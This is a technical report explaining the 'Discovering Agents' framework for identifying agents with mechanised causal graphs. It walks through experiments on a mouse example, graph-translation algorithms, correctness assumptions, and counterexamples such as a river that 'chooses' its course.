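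In an online discussion of his work with colleagues, Kenton said he hadn't considered the method's running time in detail but thought it would be proportional to N² for N variables. The number of pairs to test does grow as N², but under leave-one-out discovery the number of experiments per pair grows at least exponentially, so the total grows faster than N². Adding the smell of cheese raised the number of pairs from 30 to 56, but it multiplied the number of experiments needed to test one arrow by sixteen. Kenton also suggested merging variables where the running time would be too long.

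### How the results can mislead

The simplest mistake is to make changes that are too small. The mouse changes its choice only when p or q crosses one half, so moving q from 0.9 to 0.6 has no effect. An experimenter who tried only those two values would leave out the arrow from the cheese to the decision rule, and if she made equally small changes to the ice, she would end up with the toy's graph. If she picks two values of q at random between 0 and 1, there is a 1 in 2 chance that both fall on the same side of one half and she misses the arrow. With five random values, the chance falls to 1 in 16.

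We can calculate where the threshold is in the mouse world, but with an unfamiliar system, the experimenter doesn't know where the thresholds are or which variables have them. The safest strategy is to make extreme changes, like the ones in the table. Kenton and colleagues assume she can do this by setting any variable's mechanism to any deterministic function of its parents. In practice, some changes would destroy the system, and others are impossible, such as making a patient respond to a drug in any way we like.

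Small changes are also harder for the mouse to detect. With p = 0.75 and the cheese on the left 90% of the time, going left succeeds 70% of the time and going right 30%. The mouse needs about eleven tries on each side before this difference is likely to stand out from chance (taking two standard errors as the cutoff). If the cheese is on the left only 55% of the time, the success rates are 52.5% and 47.5%, and the mouse needs about 800 tries on each side. An experimenter who stops after a hundred nights will see no change in policy, although a perfectly informed mouse would have switched.

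Finite samples can also produce false arrows. Algorithm 1 tests whether two distributions are exactly equal, but an experimenter has only observed frequencies, which almost always differ a little even when the distributions are equal. Suppose the toy wobbles and rolls left one night in ten, whatever she does. To test whether it responds to the cheese, she compares six pairs of cheese settings for each of the 32 ways of fixing the other variables, which makes 192 comparisons. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, she should expect nine or ten false alarms, and one is enough for the algorithm to draw an arrow.

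She can demand stronger evidence before drawing an arrow, but then she needs more nights in each setting. The two tests for terminal edges can also produce opposite errors. In step 3, she labels an arrow when she sees a response, so noise can make a toy look like an agent. In step 4, she removes the label when she sees a response, so noise can make an agent look like a toy. No cautious threshold protects against both errors. Kenton and colleagues don't offer a statistical version of the procedure or prove error rates for finite data.

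### Cheaper experiments and observational data

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out discovery isn't necessarily the most efficient method. They forbid cycles among the object-level variables, so an experimenter could use a faster method there that assumes there are none. They cite a 2005 paper by Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines on how many experiments are enough to identify all the causal relations among n variables. Such methods don't apply to the arrows between mechanisms, which can form cycles. For those arrows, Kenton and colleagues suggest a method that Forré and Mooij published in 2018 for models with cycles and hidden common causes, but warn that faster methods usually require extra assumptions.

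An experimenter can also save effort by choosing interventions that suit the system. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) studies simulated chain reactions, in which one object sets off the next, by blocking one object at a time and recording what no longer happens. The researchers looked for the smallest number of blocks per object that recovered the exact graph in at least 95% of 100 random trials. With the same number of episodes, methods that relied on watching which objects collided or which moved first made large errors. Some effects were delayed or happened without contact, and several chains ran at once, so the order of events was a poor guide to what caused what.

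Those results support experiments over observation, but the problem was easier than finding an agent. Blocking a domino stops everything that depends on it, so each experiment provides information about many arrows at once. Dominoes also don't have to learn that the experimenter has changed something, whereas most of the time in an experiment on a mouse is spent waiting for it to adapt.

Kenton and colleagues assume access to experimental data throughout and leave inferring agents from observational data to future work. Natural changes can sometimes take the place of experiments. If a cold winter makes the ice more slippery and the mouse changes its route, we have some evidence that it responds to the ice. But the winter may also have changed other things, such as how hungry the mouse is or how strongly the cheese smells. And if the ice and the cheese never change, we can't distinguish the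 mouse from the toy by observation, however much data we collect.

An agent that is good at getting what it wants may produce particularly uninformative records. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tested how well a program could recover a causal graph from demonstrations by several agents. The further the demonstrators were pushed away from pure goal-seeking, the fewer errors the recovered graph contained, with a correlation of −0.75. The likely reason is that pure goal-seekers leave many actions untried, so a mouse that always goes right never shows us what happens on the left. The study didn't try to identify agents, but the same problem should arise in that task.

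### Whether anyone needs to run it

Kenton and colleagues worked through their examples analytically and did not run Algorithm 1 on a trained system or a real mouse. For the mouse, they started from a known game, calculated the best choice for different values of p and q, and deduced which arrows the procedure would find. They treated their other examples, including several designs for AI systems, the same way. This shows that the definition gives sensible answers when we already know how a system would adapt, but not that an experimenter could discover an agent she didn't know about.

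There still seems to be no published implementation of the full procedure, even from 2025 or 2026. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), whose authors include MacDermott, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, describes the earlier algorithm as theoretical and not usable in practice. It also objects that the earlier work leaves open what counts as a mechanism variable. It proposes instead a numerical measure of how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, and computes it for policies in a small simulated world. Computing this measure requires running various policies in the environment, so observational data alone isn't enough.

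Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on *Agent Incentives*, raised a similar objection in the discussion of the post by Kenton and colleagues. He agreed that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. But a physical system doesn't come with that division, and Carey doubted that anyone could give a formal rule for it. It is unclear, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. He concluded that there was no full procedure for identifying agents, and that the definition was more useful for showing how hard the task is than for carrying it out.

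Everitt agreed that the method depends on the division between object-level and mechanism variables, but thought we could work it out from repeated play. If a system plays a game repeatedly and we know the game's object-level variables, we can derive the mechanisms from how one round affects the next, as in the two-round bandit. This answers Carey's objection for systems with clear rounds, but it doesn't help much with a reflex, which works the same way throughout an animal's life.

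Everitt wrote that the main value of the work was conceptual and that it was "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms existed. A reader pointed out that the paper repeatedly mentions experiments, empirical data and real systems. Everitt conceded that he had put it slightly too strongly. He said it mattered that experiments could detect agents in principle, because this grounds our thinking even when we can't run them. He didn't expect anyone to automate the discovery of causal graphs soon, and said that this had never been the purpose of influence diagrams.

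I think this is a good defence of the definition but a weak one of the algorithm. If two researchers disagree about whether part of a system is an agent, the procedure reduces their disagreement to whether that part's policy would change under a particular intervention. They can often settle that by thinking about how the system works, without running 128 experiments, but only if they understand it well enough to predict how it would adapt. They would have to run the experiment for a large neural network whose workings nobody understands, which is where a way of discovering agents would be most useful.

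The claim became more modest between versions. Kenton and colleagues posted the preprint on 17 August 2022 and revised it a week later. Its abstract describes an algorithm "for discovering agents from empirical data". The abstract of the 2023 journal version, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), refers instead to discovering "the presence of agents" and adds "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

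The word "presence" fits Kenton's earlier comment in the online discussion that he expected merging variables not to change whether the procedure found any agents, though it could change how many it found and which variables it marked as decisions and utilities. He had no results to support this at the time. The other additions make explicit that the experimenter has to choose the variables before her first experiment, which the procedure had always required. The lemmas don't cover how to choose them.

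## Translating between causal graphs and influence diagrams

Running Algorithm 1 on the experimenter's chosen variables produces a mechanised causal graph with some arrows labelled as terminal. Researchers who study incentives mostly work with influence diagrams, which leave out the mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues provide an algorithm for translating in each direction. They regard the mechanised graph as a physical description of a system and the influence diagram as a decision-theoretic description of the same system. The two aren't quite equivalent, because a mechanised graph can contain dependences that an influence diagram can't show.

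### From a mechanised graph to an influence diagram

Algorithm 2, agency identification, uses only the arrows and their labels, so it requires no further experiments:

1. For each terminal edge W̃ → Ṽ, mark V as a decision and W as a utility.
2. Mark every other object-level variable as a chance variable.
3. Give decisions and utilities the same colour if a series of terminal edges connects their mechanisms, whichever way the arrows point. Each colour is one agent.
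4. Delete the mechanisms and keep the arrows between object-level variables.

The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, Ũ → D̃, so D becomes a square and U a diamond. The position X becomes a circle because the edge X̃ → D̃ isn't terminal. The wind-up toy has no edges between mechanisms, so all three of its variables become circles and the result is an ordinary causal graph with no agents.

In the job market example, terminal edges run from the worker's payoff mechanism to the worker's decision rule and from the firm's payoff mechanism to the firm's decision rule. The two decision rules also affect each other, but the edges between them aren't terminal, so Algorithm 2 ignores them when it assigns colours. Otherwise, it would treat any two players who responded to each other as a single agent.

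The colouring in Algorithm 2 treats two agents as one if they value the same variable. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) imagine one agent who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another who wants as few as possible. If the graph has one variable for the number of bicycles, terminal edges run from its mechanism to both agents' decision rules, so the algorithm groups the two opponents together. We could give each agent its own utility node, but the two nodes would be related by logic instead of causation, since nobody could change one while holding the other fixed. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a utility as a function of the variables instead of as a node in the graph.

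### Open and closed paths

Translating an influence diagram into a causal graph is harder than the reverse. Algorithm 3, mechanism identification, must identify which mechanisms could affect each decision rule. The diagram contains no numbers, so we can't calculate the best policy and see what changes it. The algorithm instead uses d-connection, Pearl's test for whether learning about one variable can give us information about another, given what we already know.

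To apply the test, we trace every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Each variable along a path sits in one of three patterns:

- **Chain (A → B → C).** The path is open until we know B. The mouse's choice tells us something about whether it got the cheese, but not if we already know where it ended up.
- **Fork (A ← B → C).** The path is again open until we know B. A degree can tell us about a worker's temperament, and therefore about what the firm stands to gain by hiring them. If we already know the worker's temperament, this path is closed.
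- **Collider (A → B ← C).** The path is closed until we learn B or something that B affects. If the mouse can't smell the cheese, its position tells us nothing about where the cheese was. But if we learn that it got the cheese, its position gives the location away.

A path is open if it is open at every variable along the way. Two variables are d-connected if at least one path between them is open, and d-separated otherwise.

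Mishra and colleagues apply the test to the two payoffs in the job market. Temperament and the hiring decision each affect both payoffs, so the payoffs are d-connected if we know nothing else. If we know the worker's temperament and whether the firm made an offer, every path between the payoffs is blocked, and learning one payoff gives us no more information about the other.

If two variables are d-separated in a graph, they are independent in every model with that graph. If they are d-connected, they are dependent in at least one such model, but not necessarily in the one we are studying. For example, the mouse's choice and position are d-connected but independent when p = 0.5.

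### s-reachability

In 2003, Koller and Milch used d-connection to test when the decision rule at one decision can affect which rule is best at another. Hammond and colleagues extended this test, called s-reachability, to the mechanisms of chance and utility variables.

To test whether V is s-reachable from an agent's decision D, we add a new variable V̂ to the diagram, with a single arrow V̂ → V. It represents the way V works. V is s-reachable from D if

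V̂ is d-connected to U_D, given D and the parents of D

where U_D is the set of that agent's utilities that lie downstream of D. We treat D and its parents as known because the agent chooses an action separately for each situation it might observe. The test therefore asks whether the result of a given action in a given situation could depend on how V works.

In the original mouse world, D has no parents, so we treat only D as known. To test X, we add X̂ and find the path X̂ → X → U. This chain is open because we don't know X, so X is s-reachable. To test U, we add Û, which has an arrow straight to U that nothing can block, so U is s-reachable too. The mouse's decision rule can therefore depend on both the ice and the cheese, as we found earlier by calculating its best choice.

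The test is more informative if we make the cheese's location a separate variable C. Suppose the mouse can smell the cheese, which adds an arrow from C to D. We now treat both D and C as known. The new variable Ĉ can reach U only through C, by the path Ĉ → C → U or Ĉ → C → D → X → U. Both paths are chains at C, so knowing C closes them, and C isn't s-reachable. This means the mouse doesn't need to know how often the cheese is on the right, because it can smell where the cheese is tonight.

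If the mouse loses its sense of smell, we no longer treat C as known, so the path Ĉ → C → U opens and the mouse's best rule can again depend on how often the cheese is on the right. Removing one information edge therefore adds an arrow between mechanisms. Mishra and colleagues point out that we have to update the mechanised graph whenever an intervention changes the game this way.

We can test the job market in the same way:

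| Mechanism | s-reachable from the worker's decision? | s-reachable from the firm's decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's temperament | No | Yes |
| Worker's decision rule | Not applicable | Yes |
| Firm's decision rule | Yes | Not applicable |
| Worker's payoff | Yes | No |
| Firm's payoff | No | Yes |

The worker's decision rule is s-reachable from the firm's decision through a path that runs from the rule to the degree, back to temperament and on to the firm's payoff. The rule and temperament both affect the degree, making it a collider, so the path is open only because the firm can see the degree. This is why the firm's best hiring rule depends on which workers go to university.

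### From an influence diagram to a mechanised graph

With this test, Algorithm 3 has three steps:

1. Give every variable V a mechanism Ṽ, with an arrow Ṽ → V.
2. For each decision D and each other variable V, draw Ṽ → D̃ if V is s-reachable from D.
3. Label that arrow terminal if V is a utility of the agent that makes decision D, and a directed path runs from D to V without passing through another of that agent's utilities.

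For the mouse, step 2 draws X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃. Step 3 labels only Ũ → D̃, because U is a utility and the path D → X → U contains no other utility. Algorithm 3 thus produces the graph that Algorithm 1 finds by experiment, using two checks of a small diagram instead of 128 distributions. But it can't discover that the mouse is an agent, because the diagram already marks D as the mouse's decision and U as its utility.

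The preprint's pseudocode omits the condition in step 3 that V must be a utility, although the surrounding text and Lemma 3 include it. Following the pseudocode literally would also label X̃ → D̃ as terminal, since a directed path runs from D to X. Algorithm 2's output would then imply that the mouse values being on the right for its own sake.

Algorithm 3 is useful for checking a diagram someone has already drawn. The diagram of the mouse that can smell implies that changing how often the cheese is on the right won't change the mouse's policy, but making the ice slippery enough will. An experimenter can test these implications without running all of Algorithm 1. If either turns out to be false, then either the diagram is wrong or the mouse doesn't choose as well as the theory assumes.

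### Why the two methods agree

Lemma 3 connects the diagram to the experiments. For step 2, it shows that Algorithm 1 finds an arrow Ṽ → D̃ into a decision rule if and only if V is s-reachable from D. For step 3, it shows that an arrow from one of the agent's utilities is terminal if and only if a suitable directed path exists.

To see why the first part holds, suppose that V isn't s-reachable from D. For each situation the agent might observe, it chooses the probabilities π(d) of its actions to maximise

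Σ_d π(d) Σ_u P(u | d, observations) × u

where u is its total utility from the utility nodes downstream of D. Algorithm 1 holds all the other mechanisms fixed, so Ṽ can affect this sum only through P(u | d, observations). But V isn't s-reachable, so V̂ is d-separated from those utilities once we know the action and the observations, and this probability is the same whatever Ṽ is. The agent faces the same problem before and after the change. If it always breaks ties in the same way, it chooses the same rule, and Algorithm 1 finds no arrow.

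For example, when p = 0.75 and the mouse smells cheese on the right, going right succeeds with probability 0.75 and going left with probability 0.25. These probabilities are the same whether the cheese is on the right nine nights in ten or one night in ten. If the mouse couldn't smell, they would depend on how often the cheese was on the right.

Kenton and colleagues borrow a construction from Koller and Milch for the converse. Whenever V is s-reachable, we can choose parameters for the diagram that make the agent's best rule depend on V's mechanism. An experimenter can produce these parameters in the real system if she can set the other mechanisms freely. If she can make only mild changes, she may find fewer arrows than Algorithm 3 draws.

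The lemma also assumes that agents choose well even in situations that never arise. Suppose the cheese is always on the right. A mouse that can smell the cheese never detects it on the left, so its plan for that situation doesn't affect its expected utility, and any such plan can be part of a best response. If the cheese starts appearing on the left some of the time, some of those plans become mistakes.

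For agents that play best responses in this weaker sense, Hammond and colleagues give a broader test, which also counts a mechanism as relevant if it can affect how likely the agent is to make each observation. This test adds an arrow from the cheese's location mechanism to the decision rule of the mouse that can smell, and one from the temperament mechanism to the worker's decision rule in the job market. For a mouse that learns by trial and error, this test probably gives a better description than s-reachability does, because the mouse gets no practice at responding to smells it never meets.

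### There and back again

By Theorem 2, translating an influence diagram into a mechanised graph with Algorithm 3 and back with Algorithm 2 recovers the original diagram. Neither algorithm changes the arrows between object-level variables, so we only have to check the labels and colours. Algorithm 3 gives every decision at least one incoming terminal edge and every utility at least one outgoing terminal edge, and adds no other terminal edges. Algorithm 2 then recovers the labels correctly and identifies each agent from how its terminal edges connect.

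Theorem 2 covers only diagrams that satisfy the conditions of Theorem 1, which guarantees that the experiments followed by Algorithm 2 produce the right diagram. Translating other diagrams to a causal graph and back can change them. For example, suppose the mouse values both getting the cheese, U, and the energy it gains from it, E. We might draw this as D → X → U → E. Every directed path from D to E passes through U, so Algorithm 3 draws Ẽ → D̃ without a terminal label. Algorithm 2 then marks E as a chance variable, so the resulting diagram no longer shows that the mouse values energy.

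Kenton and colleagues' conditions exclude this diagram. We can fix it by adding a chance variable for whether the mouse eats the cheese, with separate arrows to U and E. The mouse can then affect its energy, E, without going through U, and both goals are preserved.

A round trip that starts from a mechanised graph is less certain to return the original graph. Theorem 3 guarantees that it does if the graph comes from a game that satisfies the conditions of Theorem 1 and every mechanism with an incoming arrow from another mechanism also has an incoming terminal edge. Under these conditions, only decision rules may respond to other mechanisms. Lemma 3 then determines all the arrows between mechanisms, so Algorithm 3 can restore them.

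The second condition is restrictive. Three object-level variables have six possible arrows between their mechanisms, but in the mouse's diagram, Algorithm 3 can restore only the two that point to D̃. If a graph contains no decisions, the algorithm can't restore any arrows between mechanisms.

Tilting the mouse's floor slightly to the left shows what this loses. If the ice is rough, the cheese stays where we put it, usually on the right, but if the ice is smooth, the cheese usually slides to the left before the mouse arrives. The location of the cheese now depends on the state of the ice, so the mechanised graph has an extra arrow, X̃ → Ũ. This arrow isn't terminal, because the cheese doesn't slide in order to achieve anything.

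Algorithm 2 turns the mechanised graph into the usual influence diagram, D → X → U, with D as the decision and U as the utility. Algorithm 3 then restores X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃ but not X̃ → Ũ. The level floor and the tilted floor have different mechanised graphs but the same influence diagram.

The missing arrow can reverse our prediction of what the mouse will do. Suppose that both floors start with rough ice, with p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, so the mouse goes right. We then make the ice so smooth that p falls to 0.25:

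| Floor | Probability that the cheese is on the right | Success if the mouse goes right | Success if the mouse goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Tilted | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

On the level floor, the mouse should switch to going left. On the tilted floor, it should keep going right, because the change in the cheese's location cancels out the change in the ice. Someone who knew only the influence diagram and the original numbers would probably assume the cheese had stayed put, and so predict the wrong choice on the tilted floor. Kenton and colleagues found a similar dependence hidden in a published diagram of a recommender system, where the way users change their opinions can affect how the system predicts their clicks.

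We can keep the missing information by making the state of the ice an object-level variable. Its mechanism then determines how often the ice is smooth, and its arrows to the mouse's position and U show that it affects both. But we have to know about the dependence before we can draw it, because we can't tell from the diagram D → X → U that anything is missing.

### Other uses of mechanised graphs

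Mishra and colleagues have since applied mechanised graphs to the design of taxes and rewards, and to games where one player gains an advantage by committing to a policy before play begins. Jørgensen and colleagues have used them to define when a group of agents acts as a single agent, and to measure how far voters do so under different voting rules.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses mechanised causal graphs to compare theories of rational choice. Its main example is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Your action D doesn't cause the prediction P, but how the predictor makes its prediction depends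 on your decision rule, which gives an arrow D̃ → P̃. If we treat the predictor as part of the environment, an influence diagram would lose this arrow.

The theories differ in what they do to this graph:

- Evidential decision theory conditions on the action, using E[U | D = d]. Taking the closed box alone is evidence that it is full, so it is worth $990,000 on average, against $11,000 for taking both.
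- Causal decision theory intervenes on the action, using E[U | do(D = d)]. The intervention cuts the link between the action and the decision rule, so the prediction stays the same and taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more.
- Functional decision theory intervenes on the decision rule, using E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]. This changes the prediction as well as the action, so it recommends taking the closed box alone.

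When the agent observes something before acting, evidential and causal decision theory also condition on the observation, but functional decision theory doesn't. This matters if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects that you would take just that box if you saw it full. Evidential and causal decision theory then recommend taking both boxes, since you can already see what is inside. Functional decision theory still recommends leaving the $1,000, because agents who follow that rule nearly always find the million.

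In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the agent intervenes on a logical fact about how its decision function behaves. If an identical copy of the agent runs elsewhere, the intervention changes the copy's behaviour too. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet explain how an experiment could, even in principle, determine the effects of such an intervention.

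## When the procedure is guaranteed correct, and systems that break it

The round trips between graphs and influence diagrams rely on the conditions of Theorem 1, the main correctness result in *Discovering Agents*. The theorem concerns a real system that is a causal game whose decisions, utilities and agents the experimenter can't see. If the system satisfies five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers its true influence diagram.

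### The five assumptions

- Connection: each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
- Best response: whatever mechanism interventions we make, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation it could face.
- Tie-breaking: when several decision rules are equally good, the agent always chooses between them by the same fixed order of preference.
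- Terminal edges: these point only to the mechanisms of decisions.
- Free intervention: we can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents, or set it to any constant if it has none.

To check connection, we draw an arrow from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it can reach without passing through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected piece of the resulting graph must contain all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent. In the mouse example, this graph is a single arrow from D to U, and in the job market example it has two pieces, one for the worker and one for the firm.

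Suppose the mouse also chooses where to sleep, and its comfort at night has nothing to do with the cheese. The drawing now has two unconnected pieces, so the procedure reports two agents. Kenton and colleagues accept this because their experiments can't distinguish one agent making two unrelated decisions from two agents making one each. They assume that only separate agents reason about their decisions separately.

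The best-response assumption includes several others. Agents must be able to find out about our interventions. In Mishra and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, Bob couldn't find out that somebody had made Alice an offer. Agents must also make good use of what they observe, so that we can interpret an arrow pointing into a decision as information.

### How the proof works

The proof has to show that the arrows, decisions, utilities and colours are all correct. Leave-one-out discovery finds the arrows between object-level variables, but it could miss information that an agent ignores. For example, when p = 0.5, a mouse that can smell the cheese gains nothing by using the smell. Free intervention solves this problem because we can impose the rule "go towards the smell" on the mouse and see that its choice then depends on the cheese's location.

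To show that the procedure finds a decision D, the proof constructs an experiment:

1. By connection, a path leads from D to one of the agent's utilities, U, without passing through another. We use free intervention to make each variable on the path copy the one before it, and to make everything else ignore D. U is now 1 if the agent chooses action 1 and 0 if it chooses action 0.
2. By best response, the agent chooses action 1.
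3. We reverse the last link, so that U is 1 only if the agent chooses action 0. The agent switches, even if we have cut U off from its own children, so Algorithm 1 labels the arrow Ũ → D̃ terminal.
4. We cut D off from its children. Every decision rule now gives the same expected utility, so by the tie-breaking assumption the agent keeps the same rule whatever we do to U. The label stays.

For the mouse, this means stopping it from slipping, moving the cheese from right to left, and then switching on the conveyor belt.

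The proof must also show that Algorithm 1 marks nothing else as a decision, and this part relies entirely on the terminal-edge assumption. The algorithm may at first label an arrow into another variable's mechanism, but the assumption guarantees that the algorithm's second test will remove the label.

The same experiment shows that every utility has an outgoing terminal edge. No other variable has one. If a non-utility variable W did, the edge would lead to a decision rule, by the terminal-edge assumption. But if we cut W off from its children and hold the other mechanisms fixed, changing W̃ affects only W, which the agent doesn't value. No decision rule becomes better or worse, so the agent has no reason to switch rules, and the edge can't be terminal.

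The colours then follow from connection. The terminal edges are the arrows of our drawing in reverse, so each connected piece is one agent.

We can detect a decision even if the agent doesn't optimise perfectly. In the experiment above, the right action yields 1 and the wrong one yields 0. A mouse that accepted any rule with an average payoff within 0.4 of the best would choose action 1 at least 60% of the time before the reversal and at most 40% of the time after it, so we would still see it adapt. But it might switch between acceptable rules when we changed something irrelevant, which could add a false arrow or remove a correct label.

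Hammond and colleagues allow for imperfect agents by making the graph depend on the rationality relation. In their minimal mechanised graph, a mechanism has an arrow to a decision rule exactly when the mechanism is relevant to that rule under the chosen relation. So a perfect mouse and an easily satisfied one can have different graphs in the same world.

### When only some of the assumptions hold

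Kenton and colleagues also give looser conditions under which Algorithm 2 will find a decision, though it may mark other variables as decisions too. Our variables must include the agent's utility or something on the path to it. The agent must care enough about that variable for the variable's mechanism to affect the agent's behaviour. We also need interventions that change the agent's best policy and allow the agent to adapt its policy in response.

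These conditions aren't quite enough, because the hungry mouse that leans towards the smell of cheese even on a moving belt can satisfy all of them, and Algorithm 2 would still miss its decision. We would need to add at least a weak form of the tie-breaking assumption.

Even with perfect data, a negative result may mean only that we left out a variable, made changes that were too mild, or didn't let the agent learn about them. A positive result is reliable only if we can rule out non-agents that adapt as agents do, and the terminal-edge assumption rules them out by stipulation. For a system with no agents, making this assumption means assuming that Algorithm 1 will find no terminal edges, which is what the experimenter wanted to find out.

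### A river that chooses its course

Many physical systems settle into a new equilibrium when their surroundings change. Kenton and colleagues don't test their procedure on such a system, so the following analysis is original to this report.

A river splits into two channels around an island. Water runs faster in the steeper channel and erodes its bed more. Over the years, that channel deepens and takes most of the flow, while the other fills with silt. D is the channel that carries the main flow on a given day, and S is the speed of that flow, so the graph is D → S. An episode is one day, and we give the river years to settle after each change. We assume that the main flow starts each trial in the right-hand channel and stays there unless the left is steeper.

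| Left channel | Right channel | Where the river settles |
|---|---|---|
| Steep | Gentle | Left |
| Gentle | Steep | Right |
| Steep | Steep | Right |
| Gentle | Gentle | Right |

In the first two rows, the river's course changes with how speed depends on the channel, which gives the arrow S̃ → D̃. S has no children in the graph, so the arrow passes the first test for a terminal edge. We cut off the effects of D by making the two channels equally steep. In the last two rows, the river stays on the right whether both channels are steep or both are gentle, so the arrow passes the second test too. Algorithm 2 therefore labels the river an agent, with its course as the decision and speed as the utility.

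Some other equilibrating systems fail the second test. Suppose a river runs under a narrow bridge and scours its bed. The water slows as the bed deepens, until it is too slow to move sand. In the graph, depth affects speed, and speed affects erosion. If we replace the sand with gravel, the bed settles at a shallower depth, so the depth responds to the erosion mechanism.

We then cut off the effects of depth by adjusting the banks so that the water runs at the same speed at any depth. Sand still washes away down to the rock, while gravel stays in place. The depth still responds, so Algorithm 1 removes the label and finds no agent. Erosion lowers the bed whether or not the depth affects erosion, but the river around the island changes course only when one channel is steeper than the other.

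A ball in a bowl passes both tests. It settles at the lowest point and moves if we reshape the bowl, but on a flat surface of any height it stays where we put it. Flint counted the ball and the bowl together as an optimising system. The causal procedure goes further and labels the ball's position a decision and its height the utility.

We could accept that the river and the ball are very simple agents. The terminal-edge assumption would then be true by definition, but many ordinary physical systems would count as agents. If we say they aren't agents, the assumption becomes a factual claim about each system, which the experimenter has to justify before relying on a positive result.

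A stricter procedure could require a good response to every possible intervention. The river would fail if the faster route began behind a low ridge, because the water would never get over the ridge. But many animals would fail such a test too.

### Mechanisms that depend on one another

The terminal-edge assumption is a weak version of the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which much of causal machine learning relies on. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) states the principle as follows: a change in one mechanism neither informs nor influences any other. The paper uses this principle to make a language model's internal features easier to change one at a time.

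The mouse violates both parts of the principle. Its decision rule responds to the cheese, and we can also learn about the cheese from the rule. Suppose we know that p = 0.75 and that the cheese is usually on one side, but not which side. If we learn that the mouse always goes right, we can infer that the cheese is usually on the right.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for every agent's decision rule and for every mechanism that is strategically relevant to one, which they identify using s-reachability. In the mouse's original world, these mechanisms include the ice and the cheese. Changing either one can change the mouse's rule, but changing the rule affects neither. On a level floor, the ice and the cheese are also independent of each other.

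So methods based on the principle may go wrong when agents help generate the data. Kenton and colleagues give sociological data and data from reinforcement learning agents during training as likely examples. They hope Algorithm 1 can identify the dependent mechanisms, so researchers can apply the principle only where it holds.

However, dependence between mechanisms doesn't show that there is an agent. The terminal-edge assumption allows the tilted floor's arrow from the ice to the cheese, because that arrow isn't terminal. The assumption rules out only dependences like the river's, which disappear when the responding variable has no effects.

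In the other direction, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if none of the parts we merge into a single variable has a mechanism that responds to anything, the merged variable can't be what they call a non-trivial agent. Their definition of a non-trivial agent is very broad. Any variable trivially maximises a constant utility, so any variable whose mechanism responds to something qualifies, including the depth of the riverbed under the bridge. Because the definition is so broad, the result rules out more.

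The result requires that the simpler description distinguish all the values of the merged variable's parents. Suppose a toy rolls right when it smells Cheddar and left when it smells Brie. If we record only that it smelled cheese, the toy will seem to have changed its decision rule when the supply switches from Cheddar to Brie.

### Two agents who want the same thing

Kenton and colleagues consider connection less benign than the other assumptions and give two games that violate it. One is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In it, a human knows what she wants and a robot has to infer it from her actions. Each makes two decisions, and they share a utility that depends on her preference and all four decisions.

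All four decisions lead to the same utility, so both agents are in one connected piece of the drawing. Kenton and colleagues believe that Algorithm 1 still finds the correct mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 merges the human and the robot into one agent, as it did with the two agents who cared about bicycles.

They suggest separating the two with a condition called sufficient recall, which holds when no agent's decision rules form a cycle in the mechanised graph. For example, in a shorter game, the human wants tea or coffee and presses a red or blue button. The robot sees the button and brings a drink, and both get 1 if it is the drink she wanted. The robot's best rule depends on what she uses each button to mean, and her best rule depends on how the robot interprets the buttons, so their rules form a cycle.

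If one agent made both decisions and remembered its preference, it would bring itself the right drink whichever button it had pressed. Its rule for choosing a drink wouldn't depend on its rule for pressing buttons, so there would be no cycle. A cycle within a supposed single agent therefore suggests that it may be two. But the condition would also count a forgetful person who leaves herself notes in code as two agents, because her rule for writing the notes and her rule for reading them depend on each other.

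Jørgensen and colleagues have since asked when a single-agent model correctly predicts what a group will do. In one of their examples, two players each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 if they both choose 1, both get 1 if they both choose 0, and otherwise they get nothing. A single agent that controlled both choices would choose 1 for both. Two separate players could also both choose 0, since neither would gain by switching alone. The single-agent model leaves out this second equilibrium, so the players don't count as one agent.

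The result changes if each player assumes the other will adapt to its choice, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality. Both then choose 1, as a single agent would, and the single-agent model is correct. Whether two players with a shared utility form one agent therefore depends on how they choose. Algorithm 2 can't take this into account, because its input contains only arrows and labels.

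### Gaining only through someone else

In the other game that violates connection, one agent's action affects only the other agent's utility. Suppose a restaurant decides each evening how well to cook, and cooking well costs it nothing extra. A customer who can't see into the kitchen decides whether to eat there. The cooking affects only how much she enjoys the evening, and the restaurant's income depends only on whether she eats there.

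Tonight's cooking can't affect tonight's income, because the customer decides without knowing how good the food is. The drawing therefore has no arrow from the restaurant's decision to its income. When Algorithm 1 tests the restaurant, it holds the customer's decision rule fixed, so the restaurant earns the same however it cooks and never changes what it does. Algorithm 2 correctly marks the customer's choice as a decision, but marks the cooking and the income as chance variables.

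A restaurant that cooks well every night can attract more customers, because its cooking rule influences the customer's rule, which affects the restaurant's income. MacDermott and colleagues analysed a similar structure in Newcomb's problem, where your decision rule influences the prediction but your action doesn't. The best-response and tie-breaking assumptions rule out agents that use this kind of influence, because an agent playing a best response takes everyone else's rules as given. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use this influence and how to extend Algorithm 2 to cover them.

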